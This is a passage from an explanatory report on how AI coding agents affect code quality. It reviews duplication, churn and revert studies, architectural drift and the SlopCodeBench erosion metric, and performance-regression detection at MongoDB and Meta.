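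The share of changed lines that are moved can also fall when developers move as much code as before but make more edits of other kinds. If 25 of every 100 changed lines are moved and all other edits then double, the share drops to 14%. In the slides, the share fell from 20.6% in 2022 to 6.9% in 2025. For growth in other edits alone to explain that fall, the total number of changed lines would have had to triple. GitClear's *Canonical List of Data-Backed AI Developer Productivity and Code Quality Research* puts the rise in the median developer's productivity over those years at 9%. Productivity is not a count of lines, but a 9% rise makes a tripling seem unlikely, so developers probably did move less code.

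A changing set of customers could have a similar effect. Young projects consist mostly of new code, and a repository that is eight months old can't have any legacy refactoring. If GitClear signed up more start-ups from one year to the next, its averages would show more added lines and less upkeep even if no team had changed its habits. The sources it lists vary between reports, with health-care and telecoms companies in one and Amazon and the delivery firm Rappi in another. Following the same repositories throughout would remove most of this doubt.

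GitClear's series is good evidence that developers in its sample now add and copy more code and rearrange less, but much weaker evidence of why. When He and colleagues compared projects that adopted Cursor with similar projects that didn't, they found no statistically significant change in duplication. Duplication did grow in SlopCodeBench, where agents repeatedly extended their own programs.

### AI-written files beside human-written ones

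Comparing AI-written and human-written files from the same repository is one way to study their differences without relying on trends over time. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, searched GitHub for files with comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and removed those where the comment referred to something else, which left 19,816 AI-written files. They matched each one, where possible, with two human-written files of similar length from the same repository and in the same language, using 36,467 human-written files in total.

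A copy-paste detector marked 25.89% of lines in the human-written files as duplicates, compared with 18.69% in the AI-written files. Duplication across files accounted for the difference (24.52% versus 17.20%). Mao and colleagues think that people systematically reuse templates and shared pieces, while AI tools write new code for each task.

That result does not mean that AI tools avoid repetition. The AI-written files were about a third longer on average, even though the files were matched. If the percentages apply to files of average length, a typical file of either kind had about 50 duplicated lines. The AI-written files also had more separate clones (0.68 per file, compared with 0.53), so their duplication came in smaller pieces. The detector matched text, so if an AI tool writes show_amount because it never looked for an existing format_price that does the same job, the new function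 counts as original code.

The labels are uncertain too. Manual checks found that 12 to 15 of every 100 files classified as AI-written were not. Files counted as human-written if they had no comment mentioning AI, but many developers who use AI never mention it. The comparison also doesn't show which file came first. If an AI tool copies a block from a human-written file, the human-written file then contains duplicated code too. Most of the labelled files came from general chat tools such as ChatGPT, so the study provides little evidence about agents that can search a codebase before they write.

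Marchezan and colleagues looked for clones that share no text. They compared versions of 25 Java and 25 Python projects from 2021, 2024 and 2026. By 2026, every project showed traces of coding agents. For Python, one of their two models gave a median similarity of 0.328 between functions in the 2021 versions, 0.290 between functions added by 2024 and 0.392 between those added by 2026. None of the Python differences was statistically significant when each project counted equally. In Java, similarity was significantly lower in both later periods than in 2021.

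The drop after 2021 may come partly from the method. The 2021 versions contained about 20,000 functions per project, but each later period added only about 2,000, and a function's nearest neighbours tend to be less similar when there are fewer functions. The last two periods are easier to compare because they are about the same size, and the raw medians rose between them in both languages. More importantly for erosion, the later comparisons covered only functions new in the period, so they would miss a new function that reimplements one from 2015.

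The same researchers ran SonarQube on every version, using nine quality measures that included duplicated lines, and found quality largely stable. The significant changes they report were improvements, with fewer suspected maintainability problems per function and less estimated work to fix them. All 50 projects were established, with at least 1,000 commits and two core developers, and may have reviewed code more strictly than most. Two years of new code is also a small part of such projects, so even poor code would change the totals slowly.

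### Single changes followed for 90 days

If AI-written code is worse than it looks at review, developers should have to undo or repair it more often afterwards. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, tested this on 37,623 pull requests from 2,807 public GitHub repositories with more than 100 stars each. Five coding agents opened 33,596 of them between December 2024 and July 2025, and people opened the other 4,027. For each merged pull request, Kraishan collected the commits that touched its most-changed file over the next 90 days and searched their messages for signs that they reverted (undid) an earlier change.

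| Author of the pull request | Merged pull requests followed | Reverts within 90 days | Median size in changed lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% | 63 |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% | 495 |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% | 96 |
| Humans | about 3,000 | 11.5% | 52 |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% | 76 |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% | 61 |

Only Codex and Devin differed from humans by more than chance would explain, and they differed in opposite directions. Pooling all the agents' pull requests would have hidden this and given a rate close to Codex's, since Codex supplied most of them.

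Kraishan also divided the number of follow-up commits by the number of lines in the original change. None of the five agents had a higher rate than humans. Claude Code had by far the lowest, with a median of 0.5 follow-up commits per hundred changed lines, compared with 5.3 for humans. Most of that gap comes from the size of the changes, because Claude Code and humans differed negligibly in the raw number of follow-up commits. At these rates, a 52-line human change and a 495-line Claude Code change would each get between two and three follow-up commits.

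The added code also looked no worse. Kraishan searched it for patterns that often go with security flaws, such as a password written into the code, and found at least one in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones. Claude Code was the exception at 9.5%, but its changes were again much larger. Codex also left fewer overlong lines and fewer notes about unfinished work than people did. Kraishan concluded that "the feared debt has not materialized on these measures within this window".

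The comparison with human pull requests is only partly controlled. Kraishan chose the human pull requests from 810 repositories where agents were also active, but only 9,750 of the agents' pull requests came from those repositories. The revert table covers 23,248 merged agent pull requests, so at least 13,498 of them came from projects with no human baseline. Codex's low rate may partly reflect the kind of project where people used it, or the simple, well-defined tasks they gave it. A revert on a file may also undo somebody else's change, so files that many people edit will have more reverts regardless of who wrote the original code. The agents also date from the first half of 2025 or earlier.

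Even with perfect matching, this design would miss much of the codebase-wide erosion. Suppose an agent adds show_amount to the gift-card shop. It works on ordinary prices, so nobody reverts it, and developers don't know it is there, so they don't edit it. The pull request then gets the best possible score, with no reverts and no follow-up commits. A year later, a developer changes the price format in another file, and customers start to see two formats. Kraishan's data would end nine months before that change and would not cover the file where it was made.

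Comparing agents with people in the same codebase can also hide a decline that affects both. If agents make a repository harder to work in, people working there will also make more mistakes, and their pull requests will need more repairs. Both groups could get worse while the difference between them stays at zero. To detect this, researchers would have to compare whole repositories over time.

### Churn as waste or as prompt repair

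Harding and Kloster interpret churn as code that was incomplete or wrong when its author pushed it. This is often true, and then the first version was wasted work. But because of the two-week limit, a team could also lower its churn by leaving its mistakes alone. Deleting show_amount ten days after the merge would count as churn, but deleting it three years later would not.

More frequent commits can raise measured churn even when developers rewrite no more than before. A developer who commits every twenty minutes records corrections that someone who commits once a day would mostly make before committing. LeadDev mentions the shrinking time between commits as one of the more encouraging findings in GitClear's 2025 report.

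Churn needs to be compared with output. GitClear found that heavy users of AI produced nine times as much churn as developers who didn't use AI, but also four to ten times as much code that lasted. Their churn per unit of lasting code was therefore roughly 0.9 to 2.3 times that of non-users. The groups also differed in other ways. According to GitKraken's *The AI Multiplier Effect*, the heaviest users were mostly people who already performed well, in fast-moving teams and during their most productive weeks.

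The age of the code that developers revise may be more informative. In Harding and Kloster's data, 25.4% of the lines that developers updated or deleted in 2020 were over a month old, compared with 19.4% in 2023. This suggests that developers increasingly work on code they have just written and return less often to older code, which is consistent with the later figures on legacy refactoring. The data don't show how long new lines survive, because they exclude lines that nobody touches.

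Separating waste from repair requires finding out why each later commit changed the code. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) tracks agent-written and human-written code after the merge and classifies the intent of the commits that modify it. A customer-requested extension and a crash fix can both replace the same ten lines within a week, but only the fix suggests that the first version was bad.

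### Whether clones do harm

The usual objection to clones is that developers will change one copy and forget the others. Juergens, Deissenboeck and colleagues (2009) tested this in *Do Code Clones Matter?* by searching commercial and open-source systems for clones whose copies had come to differ. They found that such inconsistent changes were very frequent and that a significant number had caused faults. A later InfoWorld article, which GitClear lists among its press coverage, reports that cloned code is associated with 15% to 50% more defects. Part of this correlation may arise because developers both copy more and make more mistakes in difficult code.

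In *"Cloning Considered Harmful" Considered Harmful* (2008), Cory Kapser and Michael Godfrey objected to the assumption that cloning is bad in itself and described situations in which copying code is a sound engineering decision. For example, a developer who has to support a new printer might copy the code for an old one and adapt it. A single piece of code for both printers would be more complicated, and every experiment with the new printer could break support for the old one. Kapser and Godfrey judged that as many as 71% of the clones in the Apache web server and the Gnumeric spreadsheet program could be good for maintainability. Marchezan and colleagues follow them in treating similarity as a description of code and measuring quality separately.

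The two findings are compatible. Most clones can be harmless while the rest cause faults, usually depending on whether the copies have to stay the same. The code for two printers can safely diverge because the printers differ. Prices should look the same everywhere in the shop, so any difference between two price functions is a fault that will appear when some input triggers it. None of GitClear's measures separates the two cases, so an 81% rise in duplicated blocks doesn't necessarily mean an 81% rise in harm.

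Kapser and Godfrey's defence also applies best when somebody knows about the original and has a reason to copy it. It doesn't cover a developer or agent that writes a second price function without finding the first. Harding told LeadDev that it starts to get painful when a team finds "five different implementations of the same thing that are similar yet different".

Agents may make some duplication less of a problem. A tool that can search every file in seconds can update twenty exact copies of a function about as easily as one, which removes much of the old objection to Type 1 clones. Type 4 clones remain difficult because a text search for format_price doesn't find show_amount, and the line-based figures also leave them out. A developer who changes how the shop displays prices may therefore correct every copy that a search can find and still leave customers seeing the wrong amount on a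 refund.

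## Architectural drift and concentrated complexity

Suppose the gift-card shop deletes show_amount and keeps format_price. Someone still has to decide where format_price belongs in the codebase and which other parts may call it. Such decisions make up a system's architecture.

*Foundations for the Study of Software Architecture* (Perry and Wolf, 1992) describes an architecture as elements, form and rationale. The elements are the parts that process data, the data itself and the connections between them. The form is the constraints on those elements, such as which part may call which. The rationale is the designer's reasons for choosing the elements and form. Code records only some of this. A reader can see that one part calls another, but usually not whether the designer wanted it to.

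Perry and Wolf also named two kinds of architectural decay. "Erosion" means outright violations, such as a call the design forbids, which make a system brittle. "Drift" means changes made without attention to the architecture. These may break no rule, but they make the architecture less clear, so the next developer is more likely to violate it without noticing. Later authors mostly merge the two. *Understanding Architecture Erosion* (2021), a study of practitioners' views, defines architecture erosion as any divergence between the intended and the implemented architecture. In the broad sense, "architectural drift" is this divergence as it builds up over time. The broad sense suits a codebase that many people change, because readers of the code can rarely tell from a forbidden call whether its author ignored the design or had never heard of it.

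### Four shortcuts through three layers

Suppose the shop's code has three layers: pages that customers see, rules that determine things like whether a gift card has expired, and storage code that reads and writes the database. The design allows the pages to call the rules and the rules to call the storage code, but no other links. If the shop moves to another database, its developers should have to rewrite only the storage code.

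Over a year, four developers each take a shortcut that saves an hour. The last column counts the different loops through the layers that pass through each layer at most once.

| Change | Shortcut | New link | Forbidden links | Cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | The account page reads a card's balance directly from the storage code | pages → storage | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | An error message in the rules uses format_price, which sits with the pages | rules → pages | 2 | 1 |
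| 3 | The storage code asks the rules whether a card has expired before saving it | storage → rules | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | The storage code writes dates to its log with a function from the pages | storage → pages | 4 | 5 |

Each shortcut is reasonable on its own. The developer who took the first one needed a single number, and the approved route would have meant writing a function in the rules layer that only passed the number along. But that layer also contains the rule that an expired card is worth nothing, so the account page now shows some customers 20 euros that the checkout will refuse. The tests pass because they use a card that hasn't expired.

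Three layers can have six one-way links between them, and after four changes the shop has all six. The folders still have their old names, but an edit to any layer may now affect the other two.

Agents may take the same shortcuts. *ContextCov* (2026), which presents a tool that turns written instructions for agents into automatic checks, gives an example from Microsoft's code editor VS Code. A developer asks an agent for a function that tidies up file paths. The agent might put it in the "workbench" folder, next to the code that needs it, although the project's rules place such general functions in the "base" layer underneath. The function works in either place, but if code in another layer later needs it, the author of that code must either add a forbidden link to the workbench or write a second copy.

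### Comparing the code with the design

Gail Murphy, David Notkin and Kevin Sullivan introduced the reflexion model in 1995 to find such links. A developer draws the intended parts and the links between them, and writes a map that assigns each file to a part, for example everything in the checkout folder to the pages. A tool extracts the actual calls between files from the code, uses the map to turn them into links between parts, and compares those links with the drawing.

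The comparison has three possible results for each link. A convergence is a link in both the drawing and the code, a divergence is a link only in the code, and an absence is a link only in the drawing. After the fourth change, the shop has two convergences, four divergences and no absences. If the developers changed every page to read directly from storage, the link from the pages to the rules would become an absence, because no calls between them would remain in the code.

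When the code and the drawing diverge, either one may be wrong. The shop may have outgrown its three layers, in which case the drawing needs a new link. But updating the drawing takes a minute and fixing the code takes a day, so a team may be tempted to update the drawing every time. The comparison would then never show a divergence, however far the code had drifted from the original design.

Many projects have no drawing of their architecture, and few people may be able to make one. Monteiro (2014) found that, on average, 25% of a project's discussions mention design, but that very few developers take part in a wide range of those discussions.

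### Detecting drift without a design

When nobody has written the design down, tools can look for structures that cause trouble in almost any design. Researchers call these architectural smells. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, used a tool called Arcan to count four kinds in Java projects:

- dependency cycles
- hubs, which many parts use and which themselves use many parts
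- god components, meaning packages so large that they hold too many responsibilities
- unstable dependencies, where a part relies on another part that is less stable than itself

A part's instability is the share of its links that are outgoing. A part that scores 0 uses no other part, so no change elsewhere can break it. In the shop's original design, the pages score 1, the rules 0.5 and the storage code 0, counting links between layers. Every link therefore leads to a more stable layer, as it should. After the third change, the scores are 0.67, 0.5 and 0.33, and two links lead to less stable layers, one from the rules to the pages and one from storage to the rules.

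The fourth change gives every layer two outgoing and two incoming links. All three layers then score 0.5, so no dependency counts as unstable under this definition. A team that tracked only this smell would think the shop had improved, even though the change removed the last of its structure. Cycle counts miss the first shortcut, which shows customers the wrong balance but creates no cycle. Larsen and Moghaddam accept that smells are a proxy, since measuring true erosion requires an intended architecture, which isn't available for open-source projects at scale.

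By this proxy, established projects showed little erosion in their first six months with coding agents. Larsen and Moghaddam compared 74 Java repositories that had started to use agents with 77 similar ones that had not. The adopters' code grew by an extra 12.8% over that period, but their number of smells was only 1.1% higher than the comparison group would predict, a difference well within chance. Smells per thousand lines fell by 6.7%, but Larsen and Moghaddam warn against reading this as an improvement, because the old smells were still there and the adopters had only added more code around them.

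The result is reassuring mainly about cycles. An average snapshot contained 333 cycles and fewer than ten of each other smell, so the total is close to a count of cycles. The number of unstable dependencies rose by 5.8%, but the rise was not statistically significant after correction for testing four smells. Arcan would also miss a shortcut like the shop's first one. The projects were mature, and people had settled most of their structure before anyone used an agent on them.

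### SlopCodeBench and its formula

A system can follow the dependency rules between its layers and still become hard to change. If every new payment rule goes into one function in the rules layer, that function may reach 600 lines without breaking those dependency rules. Orlanski and colleagues built SlopCodeBench to measure this kind of decline in programs that agents write from scratch.

The benchmark has 36 problems with 196 rounds in total, and the researchers ran 15 models from six providers on the Python version. The specifications describe only what the program must accept and produce, with no function names or file layout. The tests stay hidden because tests that refer to internal functions would give away a design. The standard prompt includes an instruction to write a program that fully meets the specification, but none about quality.

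The measure of structural erosion rests on cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function. A function with no branches has a complexity of 1, and each branch adds 1. Each function then gets a "mass":

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of all functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, and three functions with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 20 × 10 = 200. The small ones have a mass of 4 × 5 = 20 each, or 60 together. Only the large function is above the limit, so erosion is 200 ÷ 260 = 0.77.

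A developer can bring that score to zero by splitting the large function into four functions of 25 lines each, dividing its 19 branches so that their complexities are 6, 6, 6 and 5. No function then has a complexity above 10, so the program's erosion is 0 ÷ 175 = 0.

Whether the design is better depends on where the developer split the function. If one piece reads the order, another checks the card, a third computes the new balance and the fourth writes the receipt, a developer can change the receipt without reading the other three. If the developer split the function every 25 lines and passes a dozen variables from each piece to the next, a reader has to follow the same tangled logic through four functions instead of one. Both versions score 0. A low score means that no function is very complex, which helps readers, but the code may still be divided in a way that doesn't make sense.

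The score can also jump after small changes. If four functions each have a complexity of 10, the score is 0, and adding one branch to each raises it to 1. Because erosion is a share, adding small functions lowers the score even if the large function doesn't change. Ten more small functions in the example would lower it from 0.77 to 0.43. The formula measures how concentrated complexity is, not whether the code has drifted from its design. It ignores which function calls which, so the shop's four shortcuts would hardly affect the score.

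The researchers tried limits of 8, 10 and 12 with three ways of counting lines, and the choice made little difference. In all nine combinations, erosion after one round had almost no correlation with whether the program passed the next round (−0.02 for the published formula) and a weak positive correlation with what the next round cost (0.17). The number of lines alone predicted cost much better (0.50). In these short runs, a high erosion score therefore gave little warning about the next round. Evidence that erosion matters would have to come from people who maintain code for longer.

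### Erosion in agents' programs and in human ones

Across all runs, the average program had 3.6 functions with a complexity of at least 10 at the start and 23.7 at the end. The average complexity of a program's worst function rose from 27.5 to 69.0. In Claude Opus 4.7's forge program, the complexity of the main function increased in every round, from 13 to 92.

The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that repeat other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable used only once. It rose in 75.5% of runs. Nearly all of the increase came from duplication, which grew by 96%, while the density of wasteful patterns grew by 0.3%. In *Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers*, Orlanski attributes both trends to agents extending programs by patching and copying existing code when they should restructure it.

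For comparison, the researchers measured 473 Python repositories, from hobby projects to major frameworks, at up to 30 points in each one's history.

| | Agents' programs | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Mean erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Mean verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |
| Average rise in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |

The 53% covers only the 196 of 473 repositories for which the researchers report a trend in erosion. It is close to half, so human projects had no strong tendency to concentrate complexity over their histories. Mean erosion was also similar across popularity levels, at 0.33 for projects with under 100 GitHub stars and 0.37 for those with over 10,000. Unlike erosion, verbosity rose in most human projects too.

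The last row of the table is the least reliable. Each step for an agent is a whole new specification, while a step for a human repository is the gap between two sampled commits, which may cover a single edit or several months of work. The claim that erosion grows five times faster in agents' programs therefore compares rates measured over different units.

The other rows also have a problem, because the programs differ in age and size. The agents' programs were new and small, and went through at most eight rounds. Many were command-line tools, which tend to have a main function full of branches that handle the user's options. Some of the human repositories were decades old and had up to two million lines. A young human project might well look more like the agents' programs. People solving the same 36 problems under the same conditions would have been a much better comparison, but the study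 has no such group.

The agents also worked without a reviewer, and the standard prompt included no request for clean code. There is a little evidence that human involvement matters. Software Improvement Group's *State of Software 2026* (2026) includes ratings of three well-known systems built with AI. Agents alone built two, the browser engine FastRender and Claude's C Compiler, and the firm rated their architecture as weak. It gave a better rating to OpenClaw, a personal assistant whose developers stayed involved. But browser engines and compilers are much harder to build than most software. The firm, which sells code analysis, also acknowledges that three systems are not a representative sample.

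### Asking agents for better code

A better prompt should help if agents write poorly structured code partly because nobody asks them for better structure. Orlanski and colleagues tested two prompts. The "anti-slop" prompt lists things to avoid, including very large functions, deep nesting and long chains of conditions. The "plan-first" prompt tells the agent to plan before coding, write the simple solution first and refactor at the end. Each cell below gives mean erosion over the run and then the share of rounds in which the program passed every test.

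| Model | Standard prompt | Anti-slop | Plan-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 (11.2%) | 0.42 (11.2%) | 0.55 (8.2%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 (10.7%) | 0.28 (9.2%) | 0.39 (9.7%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 (14.8%) | 0.21 (9.2%) | 0.29 (8.2%) |

The anti-slop prompt lowered erosion by a third to somewhat over half. With it, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 wrote programs with less concentrated complexity than the average human repository. So agents' code was found to be twice as eroded as human code partly because nobody had asked the agents for clean code.

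Some of that improvement may be shallow. A prompt that forbids very large functions targets almost exactly what the formula measures, and an agent can comply by cutting a function into arbitrary pieces. The same prompt tells agents to avoid "a ton of helper methods", which may discourage the worst of this splitting.

Correctness fell in most cases. GPT-5.5 passed every test in 29 of the 196 rounds with the standard prompt and in 18 with the anti-slop prompt. These numbers are small, so chance may have contributed, but correctness fell in five of the six comparisons in the table and rose in none. The anti-slop prompts also raised the cost of each round by 12.1% on average.

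The prompts rarely stopped the decline. Only GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt ended with better code than it started with. In the other cases, erosion started lower but rose round after round, much as it did without the prompts. A team that adds such instructions can expect a cleaner first version but will need something else, such as automated rules about structure, to keep later versions clean.

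### Whether stronger models erode less

Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby (2026), in *AI-Generated Smells*, concluded that models write more bloated and more coupled code as they become more capable. If that were right, the problem would grow with each new generation of models. The claims about bloat and coupling rest on different experiments, and neither claim is firmly established.

The evidence on bloat comes from 90 programming-contest problems. Qwen3-Coder 480B, the larger of two Qwen models tested, wrote 11 overlong functions and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote five, while the human solutions contained one. Zhu and colleagues noticed that the large models' overlong functions were concentrated in failed solutions. When a problem was too hard for every model, the large ones tried to cover every special case and the small ones wrote short, wrong solutions. A short wrong answer is hardly better design, so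 the pattern partly reflects how much of the problem a model attempted.

A more detailed prompt didn't help. The count rose from 11 to 13 for Qwen and from five to eight for Gemini. But that prompt also told the models to put the core logic in a single function called "solution", which encourages long functions. Zhu and colleagues suggest that models may need explicit prohibitions. The anti-slop prompt in SlopCodeBench contains such prohibitions, and erosion fell when it was used.

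The evidence on coupling comes from 20 projects built by MetaGPT, a system in which several agents play roles such as architect and engineer. It built five applications, including a Pac-Man game and an online bookshop, from four increasingly demanding prompts each. All 20 projects used Qwen3-Coder 480B, so the experiment can't show that stronger models produce more coupling than weaker ones.

Zhu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between a project's lines of code and its number of architectural smells, which they call a "Volume-Quality Inverse Law". The name overstates the result, because the correlation would be a perfect 1 if every project had exactly one smell per hundred lines, even though large projects would then be no worse per line than small ones. The law also fits poorly with the Java repositories that Larsen and Moghaddam followed, where the code grew but the number of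 smells stayed about the same. Those projects had an existing structure for new code to fit into, which the MetaGPT projects lacked.

Their more useful observation is the "modular mirage". The prompts demanded modular code, and the agents spread it over many files, but related behaviour was scattered among those files, which depended heavily on each other. As with the large function cut every 25 lines, the code looked well structured but lacked the separation that good structure is supposed to bring.

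SlopCodeBench compares more models, most of them newer. Snorkel AI, which helps fund the benchmark, runs a leaderboard called *SlopCode Bench* that adds models released since the paper. "Effort" is a setting for how much a model reasons before and while it writes.

| Model | Effort | Rounds passing every test | Mean erosion | Mean verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | High | 9.7% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
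| GPT-5.3 Codex | High | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | High | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.5 | High | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Extra high | 14.3% | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Extra high | 13.3% | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | High | 9.2% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | High | 9.7% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | High | 8.2% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
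| Claude Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Extra high | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 |

In the paper's data, erosion fell with each OpenAI model up to GPT-5.5 and rose slightly with each Claude Opus model. Neither trend continued. Every later OpenAI model on the leaderboard has a higher erosion score than GPT-5.5, and the two later Claude models have much lower scores than Opus 4.7. GPT-6 Astra passes the most rounds, but GPT-5.5 and both newer Claude models have less concentrated complexity. On this evidence, a model's general strength is a poor guide to how much its programs erode. Something more specific, perhaps how each company trains its models to edit code, seems to matter more.

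Verbosity has improved more consistently. The newest Claude models have about half the verbosity score of Opus 4.7, and GPT-6 Astra at extra-high effort scores below the human average of 0.19. The strongest models seem to have largely stopped padding their code while still concentrating branches in a few functions.

Snorkel AI doesn't label the prompts used in these comparisons. Two further GPT-5.4 entries match the paper's anti-slop and plan-first runs, so a new model's row could in principle also come from a special prompt. The scores are averages over whole runs, so a model that starts with clean code could score well even if its code then declines as fast as any other model's. The leaderboard has no figures for the rate of decline.

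Raising effort from medium to extra-high lowered the erosion score from 0.70 to 0.50 for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 0.70 to 0.56 for GPT-6 Astra, but only from 0.79 to 0.75 for GPT-6 Sol. It also raised the cost of a round from $0.99 to $4.17 for Opus 5.5 and from $1.33 to $3.87 for Astra. The share of fully passed rounds changed little, rising from 14.8% to 16.3% for Astra and falling from 14.3% to 12.8% for Opus 5.5. A team that judged the two settings by test results alone would have little reason to pay for extra-high effort, even though it produces better-structured code.

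## Performance lost in small steps

Speed and memory use exist only while a program runs, so a tool can't measure them by reading the code, the way it can count a function's branches. Both depend on the data the system holds, how many people are using it and which parts run together.

Suppose the gift-card shop's account page sends the database one query for each card a customer owns, and each query takes 2 ms. A developer tests the page with three cards, and the queries take 6 ms. Then a company buys 5,000 cards for its staff, and the same code takes ten seconds to load its account page.

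Two changes can also combine to cause a slowdown that neither causes alone. Suppose one developer keeps 300 MB of product data in memory to save database queries, and another does the same with customer data. Each measures an improvement on a laptop with plenty of memory. But if the shop's server has only 500 MB free, it has to keep moving data to disk and back, and every page gets slower.

### The arithmetic of noise

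Noise in a team's measurements limits how small a slowdown it can detect. *The Use of Change Point Detection to Identify Software Performance Regressions* (Daly, Brown and colleagues, 2020) attributes the noise in tests at the database company MongoDB to the machines and network, the software itself, and the program that generates the test load. Most of the company's tests varied by less than 10% from run to run, but some varied by 20% or more.

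Suppose the shop does much better than that, and its start-up time has a standard deviation of only 2%. A developer measures ten runs before a change and ten after it, and compares the averages. The standard error, which is the typical error in that comparison, is

2% × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 0.9%

A change that slows start-up by 0.3% is therefore very hard to detect, because that is only a third of the typical error. With ten runs on each side, a test at the usual 5% significance level would flag the slowdown only about 6% of the time, barely more than the 5% of comparisons in which it gives a false alarm when nothing has changed.

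Twenty such 0.3% slowdowns compound to a 6.2% loss (1.003²⁰ ≈ 1.062). Ten runs of today's version and ten of the version from twenty changes ago would make the loss obvious, since it is nearly seven standard errors. But those runs wouldn't show that all twenty changes contributed equally.

To detect a single slowdown four times out of five (80% power) at 5% significance, the developer needs

runs on each side ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (noise ÷ slowdown)²

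| Slowdown | Runs needed on each side, with 2% noise |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | 10 |
| 1% | 63 |
| 0.3% | about 700 |
| 0.1% | about 6,300 |
| 0.01% | about 630,000 |

Seven hundred runs on each side would take under ten minutes for a program that starts in 400 ms. For a five-minute load test, they would take almost five days per change. A team that runs a hundred different tests on every change would also get about five false alarms each time.

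The formula assumes that the errors in different runs are independent. If a cloud server is busy all afternoon, 700 runs on it will all be slow, and their average will be wrong by about as much as a single run. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments by Laaber and colleagues (2019) in which even a 10% slowdown was detectable only when both versions ran on the same cloud server in random order.

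### Finding shifts in a long series

Change-point detection requires less extra measurement because it uses results the team already has. The team keeps every result for each test, in order, and looks for places where the level shifts. If one change slows the shop's start-up by 0.3% and the time stays at the new level, every later run adds evidence of the shift. After 70 more versions with ten runs each, the team has 700 runs at the slower level without planning a special experiment.

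MongoDB uses an algorithm called E-Divisive means. Suppose eight successive versions of the shop start in 400, 402, 401, 399, 407, 409, 408 and 406 ms. The algorithm tries each place where it could cut the series in two and takes these steps:

1. It averages the differences between times on opposite sides of the cut and doubles the result. For a cut after the fourth version, this gives 2 × 7 = 14.
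2. It subtracts the average difference between times on the same side, once for each side. This leaves 14 − 1.67 − 1.67 = 10.67.
3. It multiplies the result by mn/(m + n), where m and n are the numbers of times on the two sides. With four on each side, the score is 2 × 10.67 = 21.3.

A cut after the third version scores 10.3 and a cut after the fifth scores 12.0, so the best cut is after the fourth, which scores 21.3. The algorithm then shuffles the timings to see how often chance would produce such a high score. If each side of a cut must have at least three timings, only 1 in 35 orderings of these eight would reach 21.3. If the shift passes this test, the algorithm repeats the search within each half until it finds no more significant shifts.

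The result is a point in the series, which may cover many changes. MongoDB runs most of its benchmarks every 2 or 24 hours, so a shift could come from any change since the previous run. An engineer then runs the benchmarks on the versions in between to find the change responsible.

### MongoDB's system

MongoDB used to compare each performance result with the run before it, a run from the previous week and the last stable release, and raised an alert if it differed from any of them by more than 10%. Over five months this produced 2,393 tickets, of which 24 led to something useful. After the company switched to change-point detection, the algorithm found 12,321 shifts in performance in three months. Many came from the same version of the code, so engineers had only 178 versions to examine, and 126 of those matched a problem or improvement the team thought worth tracking. Some of the improvements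 turned out to be bugs, such as a program that ran faster because it had started to skip an important check.

The system needs at least three results after a shift to detect it, and Daly and colleagues report that alerts typically arrived five or six days after the change. It can also miss a slowdown that somebody fixes soon afterwards, and it can mistake correlated noise for a shift in the code.

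Slow drift is harder to detect, because the method assumes that performance stays level between shifts. If twenty changes in a row each slow the shop by 0.3%, performance declines gradually, with no clear shift. The algorithm would probably still report one, since the two halves of the series have different averages, but it would place the shift near the middle, at a change no worse than its neighbours. The old comparison with the last stable release was partly meant to catch drift, but its 10% threshold would have been reached only after 32 such slowdowns.

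### Meta's FBDetect

Meta looks for much smaller losses by measuring its software while people use it. *FBDetect* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that monitors about 800,000 time series from hundreds of services running on millions of servers. The system can detect a change that uses an extra 0.005% of a service's processor time.

As in the shop example, the smallest detectable difference is proportional to the noise divided by the square root of the number of measurements. Meta has plenty of measurements, but detecting such small differences in a whole service would still take weeks to years. FBDetect therefore reduces the noise by measuring each function separately. It regularly records which functions are running on each server, and if a function appears in 8 of 100 records, its share is 8%. An extra 0.005% of the service's processor time is hard to see in the total,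 but if it all comes from a function with a share of 0.1%, that function's processor time has risen by 5%.

Measuring functions separately creates a new kind of false alarm. If a developer moves code from one function to another, the second function seems to have become slower although the total running time is the same. To detect such moves, FBDetect checks the total for a larger group of functions, such as all those in the same class. It also discards temporary slowdowns, which often come from server failures or bursts of traffic. Temporary slowdowns made up 99.7% of the sudden changes in performance it found in FrontFaaS, Meta's platform for running PHP code.

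In one month, FBDetect reduced about four million shifts in FrontFaaS to 217 reports. Developers gave a clear verdict on 70 of these and confirmed 49 as real. Small regressions (losses of performance) are worth finding because there are so many. FrontFaaS has about 800 regressions a year, and about a tenth of them raise processor use by only 0.005% to 0.01% each. Together, these small regressions would have wasted around 4,000 servers.

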